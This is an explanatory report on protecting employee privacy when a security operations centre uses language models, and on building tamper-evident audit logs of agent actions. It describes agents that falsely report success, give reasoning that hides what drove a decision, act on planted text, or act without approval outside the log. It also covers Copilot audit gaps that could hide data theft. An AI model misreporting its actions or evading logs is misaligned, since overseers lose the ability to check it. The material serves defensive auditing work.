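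### Statistics with differential privacy

A SOC does not always need individual records. A manager deciding how many analysts to schedule might only need the number of accounts with failed logins each day. Differential privacy adds random noise to such totals so that they reveal little about any one person. Formally, including or leaving out one person's data may change the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*^ε, where *e* is about 2.718 and ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. A smaller ε gives more privacy but needs more noise.

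*Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data* (2025) restates the guarantee as a limit on how well an attacker can guess. Suppose an attacker initially sees a 50% chance that the data include a certain employee's failed login. After reading the result, the attacker's chance of guessing correctly is at most *e*^ε / (1 + *e*^ε), which is 62% when ε is 0.5 and 99% when ε is 5. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy*, note that there is no standard way to choose ε, partly because practitioners struggle to understand what a given value guarantees.

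At an ε of 0.5, a common method would add noise with an average size of 2 to the number of accounts with a failed login. A count of 400 would still be useful, but the noise would hide whether one particular account had a failed login, because that answer is only 0 or 1. *Access Denied* (2025), which studied audits of algorithms rather than security, likewise found that samples of more than 5,000 gave reliable estimates at an ε of 0.05, while a sample of 1,000 needed about 0.5.

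Each new result also weakens the privacy guarantee. Thirty daily totals with an ε of 0.5 each can add up to an ε of 15 for an employee who might appear in all of them, which leaves almost no guarantee. Differential privacy suits occasional reports about many people, but it cannot replace the records needed to investigate the Singapore login.

### What happens when a language model reads tokens

A good test would give the same model the same security logs with and without tokens replacing the personal data, then count the attacks it missed and the people someone could still identify. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) recommends measuring the sensitive values left in the logs and how much task performance drops, and asking experts to judge the result. Few experiments with language models do this, and most measure either usefulness or privacy,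 but not both.

*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of how useful text remains after anonymization. The researchers tested five models, now superseded, on eleven general benchmarks rather than on logs. Replacing names and other identifiers with consistent tokens lowered the average score by 6.9 percentage points for Qwen2.5-72B and 2.3 for the much weaker Teuken-7B. The researchers suggest that capable models rely more on specific names. But Teuken-7B scored close to zero on two benchmarks even with the original text, so its scores on those had little room to fall.

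The loss varied greatly by task. On RGB, where a model has to find and combine facts from several documents, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32. On MUSR, which tests reasoning over long texts, it scored about the same with tokens as without them, but deleting the identifiers instead lowered its score to 0.52. Telling the model that the text was anonymised made no consistent difference.

Both tasks resemble parts of a SOC investigation. Consistent tokens are enough to tell whether two logins belong to one account, but checking whether a web address belongs to a real supplier requires the name. Some errors also came from replacing too much. For example, the software hid "Earth" and "Sun" in a question about eclipses, and the model then answered wrongly.

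Security researchers already use logs altered to hide real identifiers. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) tests agents that investigate attacks in a database where each real identifier is replaced with the same substitute throughout. A search can still link two tables by network address, but scores on altered logs alone cannot show how much the substitution reduced accuracy. *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) replaces user and computer names but keeps network addresses, ports and the names of built-in accounts such as SYSTEM. These exceptions make sense for detection. For example, an unusual action by SYSTEM can be a sign of an attack, and the name does not identify a person.

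### Identifiers that remain

Tokens protect people only if the software finds the identifiers. In *AnonShield*, Kapelinski, Lautert and colleagues (2026) report that their newest tool found 96.7% of the sensitive items in 67 records from vulnerability scans. Most of the items that every setting missed were names of software makers, so the figure may understate how well the tool protects people. The researchers did not test whether the altered records made threats harder to detect.

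Results on one kind of record may not carry over to another. The first version of the tool found 97.4% of identifiers in 763 incident reports but only 18.8% in the vulnerability records. The second version missed 8 of 21 identifiers, including an employee's surname, in a report that contained a screenshot. Identifiers are easier to replace in logs with fixed fields, because a SOC can set the software to replace everything in the account field, and the software doesn't have to recognise names.

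A log without names can still reveal who people are through their habits. *The Third-Party Access Effect* (2026) studied pseudonymised activity logs from an online reading system for students. In one dataset, knowing four one-minute periods when a student was active was enough to single out 91.3% of the students on average. A colleague could easily know four times when an employee was online. Office logs may give different results, but the study shows why a manager who knows the staff should not have unrestricted access to pseudonymised logs.

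Shorter retention reduces this risk. *Where You Are Is Who You Are* (2015) identified many people from summaries of their phone calls, web browsing or movements, and found that the length of data collection was one of the main factors in its success. If a SOC changes its key every month and stores the old keys elsewhere, an analyst can still follow a suspicious account within the month but needs permission to trace it further back.

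### Who receives the logs

When a SOC uses a hosted model, the provider receives the log entries in each prompt. The security vendor that sold the SOC its agent may also receive them, as may any outside service the agent consults. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) replaces personal data with tokens just before the call to the model, so only the tokens reach the provider and the SOC's own records of the call. The SOC keeps the list that links tokens to names and can restore the names in the model's answer.

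Providers keep some of what they receive in order to detect misuse. The table compares OpenAI's current terms for its API, the service through which businesses connect to its models, with those in Anthropic's *API and data retention* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API use | Up to 30 days in logs for monitoring abuse | Deletion within 30 days |
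| Zero data retention | Needs OpenAI's approval | Needs an arrangement with Anthropic |
| Limits for certain models | OpenAI may withdraw zero retention for a model from a particular customer, with written notice | Claude Fable 5 to 5.2 and Mythos 5 to 5.2 require 30 days unless Anthropic authorises an exception |
| Agents that the provider hosts | Not covered; stored data remains until deletion | Not covered; transcripts remain until the customer deletes them |
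| Content flagged as possible misuse | OpenAI may keep it and have people review it if it has withdrawn zero retention to investigate or prevent severe risks | Up to 2 years, and up to 7 years for the safety scores |

Some data can therefore still be stored under zero retention. Neither company's terms cover what outside tools keep, so a lookup in a threat database falls under that database's own rules. The flagging rule is awkward for a SOC because its prompts are full of attack commands and phishing emails. If Anthropic's software wrongly flags an investigation as an attack, the company may keep the log entries for two years, longer than CNIL's normal limit for the SOC itself.

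Anthropic has required 30-day data retention for its most capable models since 9 June 2026. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. SOCs want to keep logs for the same reason. By default, no employee can read the stored prompts, and a tamper-proof log records any access by reviewers. A customer with zero retention can turn on 30-day retention for one workspace without changing the others.

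OpenAI says its staff don't need access to the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which software checks related requests for misuse and reports only the type and severity of a problem to the company. The prompts stay on the customer's machines or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported the plan as a preview, and OpenAI's current terms list it as an option. If the system works, it would remove much of the conflict between privacy and misuse detection, but the announcement gives no detection rates to compare with ordinary monitoring.

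### When a court overrides the deletion date

A provider cannot always keep its promise to delete data. On 13 May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The software developer Simon Willison noted that the order covered outputs to paying API customers, which OpenAI had until then kept for 30 days.

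The order also applied to most ChatGPT subscriptions, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero retention. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that the judge filed an order on 9 October ending OpenAI's duty to preserve new data as of 26 September 2025. The company still had to keep data it had already set aside. In October 2025, it said it was storing limited user data from April to September under legal hold.

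A SOC that had sent employees' names to the ordinary API in those months could not have made OpenAI delete them on time, even though the SOC was not a party to the case. Replacing the names with tokens would have limited what the stored text revealed, and zero retention would have kept the text out of the order.

### What a local model gives up

Running the model on the organisation's own machines avoids these terms but does not protect employees from their employer, who still has all the data. *LLM4Log* (2026) adds that the organisation also becomes responsible for securing the model, the documents it retrieves, and the stored prompts and answers. A court can order the organisation to preserve those prompts and answers, but the organisation would at least know about the order and be able to contest it.

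Models that an organisation can download have caught up with closed models on at least one SOC task. The usual objection to them is that they are weaker, and *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025) found that Llama 3.3 70B lagged behind larger models at detecting attacks in logs. More recently, Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, tested 19 downloadable and 7 closed models on turning reports of new attacks into detection rules. Each model worked on 50 tasks and searched a live store of logs from simulated intrusions.

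When given enough steps to finish, the downloadable GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.74 out of 1, and Claude Opus 5, the best closed model from Anthropic or OpenAI in the test, scored 0.69. A second run of GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.70, which suggests the two models are about equal. Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on a single server, scored 0.68. The lowest score among the 26 models was 0.27, so the choice of model still matters.

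The researchers work for a security company. Their study did not include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, and it did not measure triage of real alerts or resistance to planted text. Its prices, $2 for GLM-5.3-flash and $50 for Claude Opus 5, are for hosted use. *Effective and Efficient Threat Hunting with Small Language Models* (2025) points out that the real expense of a local model is the hardware, the power and the work of keeping it available.

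A SOC can also split the work between a hosted model and a local one. The hosted model needs the names of the tables and fields, but none of the log entries, to translate an analyst's question into a SIEM query. The local model can then read the results. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) tested a related design that used the cloud only to route alerts and kept the sensitive analysis local, and reported 94.2% accuracy in classifying risk. Any data the cloud model reads to route an alert still needs the same scrutiny as any other prompt.

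### Where the conflict remains

Better design removes most of the conflict between monitoring and privacy when a detector only has to link two events to the same person. Login alerts are the clearest example, because a stable token, a country and a yes-or-no answer about travel can replace the employee's name, address and bookings. Writing detection rules and search queries seldom requires personal data.

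Using less personal data weakens monitoring when the identifying detail is the evidence. To judge whether an email about a new bank account came from a supplier, a model needs the supplier's name and address, and often the earlier messages. Deleted logs cannot show how a spy got in a year ago, however well the SOC protected them before deletion. A SOC that wants Anthropic's strongest models normally has to accept 30 days of data retention.

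For cases in between, a SOC can run its own test. It can give a model the same saved alerts with and without tokens and count how many more attacks the model misses with them. It can then ask someone who knows the office, but does not have the key, to match tokens to colleagues, and count the correct matches. The two counts would show how much the tokens reduce detection and how much privacy they provide, which most of the published experiments do not.

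## What an audit log of model actions should record and how it is protected

A SOC manager may promise staff that a model will search their data only during security incidents. Staff can check that promise only if the SOC keeps an audit log of the model's actions. The SOC also needs the log when an agent disrupts the business by mistake, to see what it did. The log has to record enough detail for both uses, and nobody should be able to alter it unnoticed.

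### What an investigator needs to know

Suppose an agent working on the Lisbon login concludes that the intruder has put malware on the employee's computer. It isolates the computer, cutting it off from the network. Minutes later, the payroll office reports that it can't pay salaries because one of its own computers has gone offline. An investigator would ask who instructed the agent, what it read, which model and settings ran, which tool it called and with what inputs, who approved the action, and what changed.

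The question of who instructed an agent can have several answers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes authority passing from a human user to the organisation that runs the agent, then to a main agent, its sub-agents and finally a tool. The paper distinguishes this chain from the path that information takes. An investigator needs to know both, because an agent may act on text planted by someone with no authority to instruct it, such as a sentence typed into a failed login.

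The model and its settings are easy to overlook because a record of a single action seldom includes them. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank has to find out which version of the model was running, with which prompts and settings, and who had approved it. In many organisations, those facts are scattered across configuration files, developers' tools and email threads.

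Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose recording eight things about every action. The invented record below follows their list.

| Question | Entry in the audit log |
|---|---|
| Who instructed the agent? | Analyst A17 asked the main agent to contain the incident. The main agent passed the task to a containment agent, limited to the computer of USER_7d41c9. |
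| What did it read? | One alert, 14 log entries and one case note, each listed by number and hash |
| Which model and settings ran? | Model version 4.2.1, instructions version 31, randomness set to zero, and a hash of the isolation tool's code |
| What did it propose? | Isolate PC-0482 (10:30:12) |
| What did the rules require? | Containment policy, version 12: ask an analyst |
| Who approved? | Analyst A22 (10:30:51), with a copy of the request as A22 saw it and a digital signature |
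| What did the software run? | Isolate PC-0428, with no end time (10:31:07) |
| What changed? | The device management system confirmed that PC-0428 was offline (10:31:09) |

The log records that the agent proposed isolating one computer, the analyst approved the proposal, and the tool isolated a different computer, so the investigator can look for the fault in the tool. If the log had kept only "computer isolated, approved by A22", the analyst would probably have taken the blame.

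Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that the approval entry contain a signature tying the approver to the specific action, because anyone who can edit a text field can type a name into it. The entry on what changed should come from the system the agent acted on, because an agent may wrongly report that it succeeded.

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated incident, the researchers looked for the record of a safety rule checking a destructive command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant one. The researchers wrote the queries themselves and did not compare their design with a commercial audit product.

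The decision that explains an action may have been made weeks earlier. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording approvals, exceptions and formal statements of compliance in the same log as technical events, each with an owner, a reason and a scope. A SOC short of staff over a holiday might let the agent isolate laptops without approval for two weeks. Unless the log contains that exception and its end date, an investigator can't tell an authorised isolation from a malfunction.

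### Whether to keep full inputs and stated reasoning

The record above lists what the agent read but omits the text itself and the agent's explanation of its decision. People disagree about whether a log should include them.

Guidance from an international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026 recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls and results together with reasoning traces, the text a model produces as it works towards an answer. The traces should cover how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Google would also log intermediate reasoning where feasible. In the payroll case, a trace might show that the agent considered asking who used the computer and then dropped the idea, which a list of tool calls would not show.

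Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave reasoning out of the log because reasoning traces differ between providers and between versions of a model, they may expose private data or trade secrets, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log them. Inputs raise the same privacy problem. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that an agent's message stream typically holds user messages, tool results and intermediate reasoning, and can contain sensitive data even if the agent never shows it to the user. For a SOC's agent, this data could include passages from employees' emails.

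Storage costs are a weaker objection to keeping every input. If a SOC's agents call a model 100,000 times a day with 80 kilobytes of text each time, the inputs would take up 8 gigabytes a day, or about 2.9 terabytes a year. Records of 512 bytes, the average size in the Agent Flight Recorder tests, would take up about 51 megabytes a day. A company that already stores its firewall logs can afford either. Much of the input text is also repeated, because an agent usually resends everything from earlier steps at each new step, so the log needs to keep only what is new.

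More seriously, reasoning traces can misrepresent what drove a decision. In 2023, Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Newer models have since replaced those, but later research by Anthropic also found that traces do not always reflect how a model reached its answer, and the Singapore guidance itself acknowledges this. Similarly, when changing a single field reversed the verdict of Wilson's triage agent, the agent still gave coherent reasoning for the new verdict.

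An investigator can still use a trace to decide what to check, but the full input is more useful for establishing what caused the decision. With the full input, the investigator can rerun the model without the suspicious field and see whether the verdict changes. This requires the same version of the model, which the vendor may have withdrawn, and several runs, because verdicts can change by chance, as they did in Canale's tests.

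A hash can't replace the full input, because it can prove that a saved log entry is the one the agent read but can't be used to recover the entry. If the SIEM deletes its logs after six months, an audit log that holds only their hashes is of little use in a dispute a year later.

Ojewale and colleagues describe a compromise in which the main log holds hashes and redacted summaries, with pointers to fuller records under stricter access. A SOC could keep the full input and reasoning for every isolated computer and locked account, because there are few of these and the people affected may complain. Closed alerts are harder because agents may close thousands a day, and a wrong closure may go unnoticed for months. For those, the SOC could store the agent's searches and the ID numbers of the entries it read, and retrieve the text from the SIEM for as long as it is kept there.

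If investigators ask another model to summarise the audit log, that model will also read any planted text the SOC has kept there.

### Linking records with hashes

Hash chaining makes changes to a log detectable. The logging software stores a hash with each record, computed as

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || r_i).

Here r_i is the new record, h_(i−1) is the hash stored with the record before it, || joins the two end to end, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The first record has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value, h₀. Each hash therefore depends on its own record and on every earlier one.

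The table shows three records from the payroll incident. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Record | Content | What goes into the hash | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 10:29 Agent searches for the Singapore address | h₀ and r₁ | 5c1e |
| r₂ | 10:31 Tool isolates PC-0428; A22 had approved PC-0482 | 5c1e and r₂ | b940 |
| r₃ | 10:36 Agent isolates another computer without approval | b940 and r₃ | e26f |

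**Someone alters a record.** Suppose an administrator changes r₂ so that A22 appears to have approved PC-0428. Anyone who recomputes the hash from 5c1e and the new text gets a different value, perhaps 71d3, which doesn't match b940. The administrator could replace b940 with 71d3, but would then have to recompute the hash of r₃, which depends on b940. This takes an instant with three records, and even a long chain can be recomputed because the calculation needs no secret. The altered chain is then consistent, and only someone with a copy of e26f from before the change could expose the forgery.

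If the administrator deletes r₃, the last record, the two remaining records still match their hashes. The log no longer contains the unapproved isolation, and again only someone with an outside copy of e26f could tell that a record is missing.

**The event never entered the log.** An agent might isolate the second computer through a script that bypasses the logging software. The log then ends with r₂ and b940, and an outside copy of the latest hash would also be b940. No calculation on this log can reveal the missing event, so the investigator has to compare the log with records from another system, such as the device management system.

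Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their system protects the events it records but does not guarantee that it records all of them. They suggest sending every tool call through a gateway in a protected part of a processor, and outsiders could verify that the gateway was running the published code. This would make the log harder to bypass, but they leave it to future work. Until then, the log's chain can be intact even if some events were never recorded. Some products also record few details of an agent's steps.

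### Protecting earlier records from an intruder

An intruder who takes over the machine that writes the log can recompute hashes as easily as the administrator can. In 1997, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described a property called forward integrity, which limits the damage by preventing the intruder from forging records from before the break-in.

Their approach adds a tag to each record, computed from the record and the machine's current secret key. At the end of each period, say one minute, the machine computes the next key with a one-way function, k_(t+1) = F(k_t), and erases the old one. An intruder who arrives at 11:00 finds the 11:00 key and can compute all later ones, but can't run F backwards to obtain the 10:31 key and so can't write a valid tag for an altered r₂. A verifier who keeps the first key in a safe place can compute every later key and check every tag.

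The protection fails if an old key survives, for example in a backup. It also doesn't cover what happens after 11:00, when the intruder can write false records with valid tags. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the same limit for their system and attribute it to earlier work by Schneier and Kelsey.

Append-only storage can stop an intruder from destroying the log, which forward integrity does not. It accepts new records but blocks changes to existing ones, including deletion, for a set period. This protection fails if someone switches it off, so the SOC's own administrators should not control that setting.

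The simplest addition is to send the latest hash to an outside party. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so sending one every ten minutes takes less than 5 kilobytes a day, and the recipient learns almost nothing about what the agent did. An intruder could then rewrite undetected only the records added since the last hash was sent. The recipient has to notice when a hash fails to arrive, because someone who plans to rewrite the log could stop sending hashes first. An auditor or a commercial timestamping service would be a suitable recipient, but not the company that sold the SOC its agent, since it may be on one side of a dispute over the log.

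### How Agent Flight Recorder works and performed

Agent Flight Recorder, presented in September 2026, combines several of these measures. For each tool call, it writes a record with the eight fields, converts it to a fixed binary format, and adds it to a hash chain. The fixed format matters because ordinary software may store the same fields in a different order, which would change the hash even though nobody had altered the record.

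Every 100 records, it also builds a Merkle tree. It hashes the records individually, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. To prove that one record belongs to the batch, the SOC needs to show only that record and seven other hashes, not the remaining 99 records. Each batch's root is hashed together with the previous result,

R_t = H(M_t || R_(t−1)),

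where M_t is the root of the new batch. A missing batch therefore breaks the link to the next one. The system publishes R_t on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly and that no single party can rewrite. The developers call this step anchoring.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the layers on a log of 10,000 artificial events. They tampered with it in four ways, at ten positions each, including the last two records. The table gives the share of attempts that each set-up detected.

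| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping records | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed one edit and one deletion, both of the final record, because no later record existed to reveal the change. The Merkle trees detected both because each finished batch has its own stored hashes. An operator could also keep two versions of the log, each internally consistent, and show one to an auditor and the other to an insurer. Comparing both with the published root shows which one is false.

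There were no false alarms. The perfect scores confirm that the software works as expected mathematically, but they are not evidence that it would withstand a skilled intruder. The test assumed that the verifier had trustworthy hashes for comparison, and the researchers note that an intruder who controls the machine can still delete the end of the log unless a copy exists elsewhere.

The overhead was small. With everything switched on, recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because it completed a batch, but the system could do that work in the background. A replay of 38 real events from a coding agent showed a similar pattern. Nobody has measured the system in a SOC, although a SIEM search usually takes far longer than any of these delays.

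Ojewale and colleagues built simpler software for a wider purpose. It chains together records of how an organisation chose, trained, tested and approved a model, and records of the model's use. Staff who don't write code can enter an approval or an exception through a short series of prompts. By default, the part that monitors a running model stores hashes of requests and answers, not their text. An organisation can also add rules, such as requiring a recorded approval before a new version goes live.

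The software is a demonstration, and its developers leave studies with real auditors to others. They caution that a log can show the order of events but not that one caused another. For the payroll incident, a SOC would want Agent Flight Recorder's records to find out what the tool did at 10:31, and the Ojewale team's records to find out who had put that version of the tool into service.

### When a public ledger adds anything

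From fees measured on a test network, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing hashes on a ledger would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and about $6,900 on Ethereum itself. Publishing more often leaves an intruder less time to rewrite records. At one event per second, publishing every 10 events instead of every 100 would cut that time from 100 seconds to 10 and raise the cost on the cheaper network to about $23 per 100,000 events.

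But few SOCs need a public ledger. The researchers themselves conclude that a hash chain and append-only storage are enough for internal audits. If two organisations have agreed on an auditor, a timestamping service or a shared log run by a third party may be cheaper and simpler. A public ledger becomes worthwhile when the parties to a dispute never agreed on anyone they both trust, which could happen if one company's agent passes a task to another company's agent and the result causes harm. A SOC and the vendor of its agent already have a contract, which can name an outside party to hold the hashes.

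The ledger may be less necessary than the test results suggest. Anchoring was the only set-up that caught a second version of the log, but the researchers didn't test any other way of keeping hashes outside the organisation. An auditor and an insurer would also discover the discrepancy if they both compared their copies with a hash at the same timestamping service. Before using a ledger, the organisation also has to publish which account on it is its own. If the organisation loses the records, the ledger proves only that they once existed.

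### Deleting personal data from linked records

The features that protect a log from tampering also make it hard to delete personal data. The GDPR's storage limit covers audit logs, and people can ask for erasure, with exceptions such as data needed for legal claims. But if the SOC removes an employee's name from r₂, the hash of r₂ no longer matches, and an auditor can't distinguish the lawful deletion from tampering.

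If all the records are due for deletion at the same age, the SOC can keep a separate log for each month. At the end of the month, it can close the log, lodge the last hash with an outside party and use that hash to start the next log. A verifier can start checking a chain at any point where the stored hash is trustworthy, so the SOC can delete a whole month when its retention period ends without affecting checks on later months.

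Deleting a single record early is harder. Agent Flight Recorder keeps the content of each record outside the chain, which holds the time, the tool's name and a hash of the content. The system can encrypt the content and store it elsewhere. If the SOC destroys the key, nobody can read the content, but every hash in the chain still matches.

The way the system creates its keys complicates deletion. A master secret yields one key for each batch, and the batch key yields a key for each record. This suits audits, because the SOC can give an auditor the keys to three records without opening the rest. But destroying one record's key doesn't make that record unreadable, since the SOC can derive the key again from the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the operator has to destroy or replace the batch key. The SOC would first have to re-encrypt any of the other 99 records it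 wanted to keep. For the same reason, the master secret must not remain available to recreate the batch key. A separate random key for each record would avoid the problem, but the SOC would have to store many more keys.

Destroying keys only partly solves the problem. The time and the tool's name stay readable, and they may be enough to identify someone in a small office. The unkeyed hash of the content also remains, which lets someone confirm a guess at short content such as a user name. Adding a long random value to the content before hashing, and destroying that value along with the key, prevents such guessing. Copies of the key in backups and decrypted copies of the content in an auditor's files must be deleted separately.

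Regulators might not accept the method as erasure. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that they would, and say it depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and how easily someone could link the remaining details to a person. Nobody can delete anything from a public ledger, so only the root of a batch should go there. The safest course is to keep names out of the audit log from the start and use the same tokens as in the security logs instead.

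### The state of logging standards

Every vendor can currently choose its own log fields, which makes it hard to follow one incident through several products. An international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, is meant to help. Its stated scope is common capabilities, requirements and a supporting information model for logging events in AI systems.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft. At that stage, at least 75% of the national bodies that vote must approve the text (ISO, 2026). DIN, the German standards institute, already calls the standard ISO/IEC 24970:2026 in *Artificial intelligence* (2026), but lists the German version as a final draft. A SOC should check which version is in force before citing the standard in a contract.

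A European companion standard, EN 18229-1, is at an earlier stage. The British Standards Institution published a draft for comment on 28 May 2026 (BSI, *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Smith explains that the international standard supplies the technical content, while the European standard connects that content to the AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding duties.

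Most SOC agents are unlikely to be high-risk under the AI Act, so the standards would be voluntary for them. Bindschaedler and colleagues also note that the Act's article on logging doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering. A SOC that wants hash chains, or wants an outside party to hold the latest hash, should require this in its vendor contract.

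## Whether audit logs of model actions are complete in practice

Hash chains protect records that logging software has written, but they can't reveal actions the software never recorded. Researchers who tested Microsoft products in 2025 and 2026 found several cases in which an action left no entry in an enabled log. An investigator who found no entry would usually conclude, wrongly, that nothing had happened.

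### Files that Copilot read without a record

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, can summarise a company document for an employee. The audit log should then show that Copilot opened the document on the employee's behalf. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes reported what a file contained without leaving this entry.

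Korman discovered by accident that the audit log was unreliable, while Pistachio was developing a feature that relied on it. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, written by Korman, explains that the gap in the log could arise by chance, but that a user could also cause it deliberately for any file.

In the Lisbon case, an intruder signed in as the employee could have had Copilot summarise customer contracts. Investigators who found no log entries might then have told those customers that nobody had read their contracts. Korman gives a similar example of an employee who collects files before leaving to start a competitor. Some of the AI-generated summaries in the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* refer to unauthorised access, but Korman describes a missing record, not a way to open files without permission.

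The log also had no second entry that could expose the gap. When Copilot opens a document, the log shows a Copilot entry instead of the ordinary file-access entry that appears when an employee opens it. Korman considers this correct because the employee did not open the document directly, but it means that if the Copilot entry is missing, the log contains no trace of the event.

Korman reported the problem to Microsoft at once. On 7 July, Microsoft marked the report as one it was trying to reproduce, and by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed. On 2 August, Microsoft said it would release a full fix on 17 August and that Korman could publish on 18 August.

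Korman then asked when Microsoft would issue a CVE number, the public identifier security teams use to track a known flaw. Microsoft answered that it assigns these numbers "when customers need to take action to stay protected", and that this fix would reach Copilot automatically. When Korman replied that this differed from Microsoft's written policy, Microsoft explained that the flaw would not get a number because it had rated it "important" and not "critical". Korman accepts that this second reason matches the policy but disagrees with the policy. In a call on 14 August, Microsoft said it had no plans to disclose the problem to customers.

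Microsoft's first reason makes sense for the software, since customers had to do nothing to get the fix, but the fix could not restore log entries that were already missing. A company that had investigated a data theft in July needed to know that its log might be incomplete. The problem may also have lasted much longer than six weeks, since Korman later learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed it about a year earlier.

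Nobody has published a count of the missing entries. Korman argues that any organisation that used Copilot before 18 August 2025 probably has an incomplete log, because the gap appeared without anyone trying to cause it. The inference is reasonable, but one tester's experience can't show how often entries went missing elsewhere. Microsoft's position is also known mainly through Korman. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* is based on Korman's post alone, and the OECD's list of press coverage includes an article in The Register whose headline calls Microsoft "mum". Microsoft's fix suggests that it accepted the main finding.

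Microsoft 365 Copilot is not a SOC tool, but Security Copilot is, and Microsoft's documentation shows that both write the same type of entry to the same audit log. Korman did not report testing Security Copilot, so it is unknown whether it had the same gap.

### Changes to an agent that left no record

An investigator also needs to know whether someone changed the agent itself. Microsoft's documentation for Copilot Studio, which companies can use to build their own agents, lists the administrative changes that the audit log records by default. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a test of that list in late August 2025. The researchers created an agent, made changes that should have produced entries, and searched the log. After 30 minutes, they found only two types of entry related to Copilot Studio, and no more of the expected entries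 had appeared after 24 hours.

Four kinds of change were missing:

- changing how users sign in to the agent, including removing the sign-in altogether
- changing or switching off a separate log of the agent's activity and conversations
- sharing the agent with more people inside the company
- publishing a new version of the agent

Together, these gaps could have hidden an entire data theft. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have opened it to anonymous users, switched off its conversation log, published the new version and extracted company data from outside. The ordinary Copilot log entry requires a signed-in user, so the anonymous questions would not have appeared there either. Datadog presents this as a possible attack, not one it observed.

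Microsoft reproduced the problem and rated it "important", but the repair did not hold.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2025 | Datadog reports the gaps to Microsoft |
| 15 September 2025 | Microsoft confirms that it can reproduce them |
| 15 October 2025 | Datadog confirms that all four kinds of change now produce entries |
| 13 November 2025 | Datadog reports that two of the four are missing again |
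| 16 December 2025 | Microsoft says it is developing another fix |
| 16 January 2026 | Datadog finds that one of the two now appears some of the time |
| 2 March 2026 | Microsoft says its engineers cannot reproduce the problem |

Log entries for changes to the sign-in and to the conversation log disappeared again, and an intruder would have the most reason to hide those changes. Datadog had also reported a fifth missing entry. Microsoft replied that this part of the log was working as intended, and changed its documentation to match.

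Both companies observed the original four gaps, so those are well established. The later failures are in dispute. Datadog followed the same procedure each time but only sometimes got a log entry, and another company's engineers may not be able to reproduce an intermittent fault like that. Datadog also sells a SIEM with rules for detecting changes to Copilot Studio agents, so it benefits from attention to the subject. Still, its retests show why a SOC can't rely on one successful check. A SOC that tested the log in mid-October would have found nothing wrong, and its result would have been out of date within a month.

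### Records that never reach the SIEM

Even if a product writes every log entry, some may never reach the place where analysts search. Graslie (2026), in *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You*, a guide for the security training organisation SANS, describes five groups of settings that affect which Microsoft 365 records a security team receives. Each group has its own administration page, permissions and way of failing, and finding that one is set correctly does not reveal a mistake in another.

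One of these settings is a subscription called Audit.General. If it lapses, records from Copilot, Microsoft Teams and Power Platform (which includes Copilot Studio) silently stop arriving. In another case, sign-in records never reach the SIEM because nobody configured their export. Graslie also estimates that OfficeActivity, a table that many analysts search, contains by default only about 40% of the activity in Microsoft's main audit log. Nothing in the table indicates that the rest is missing.

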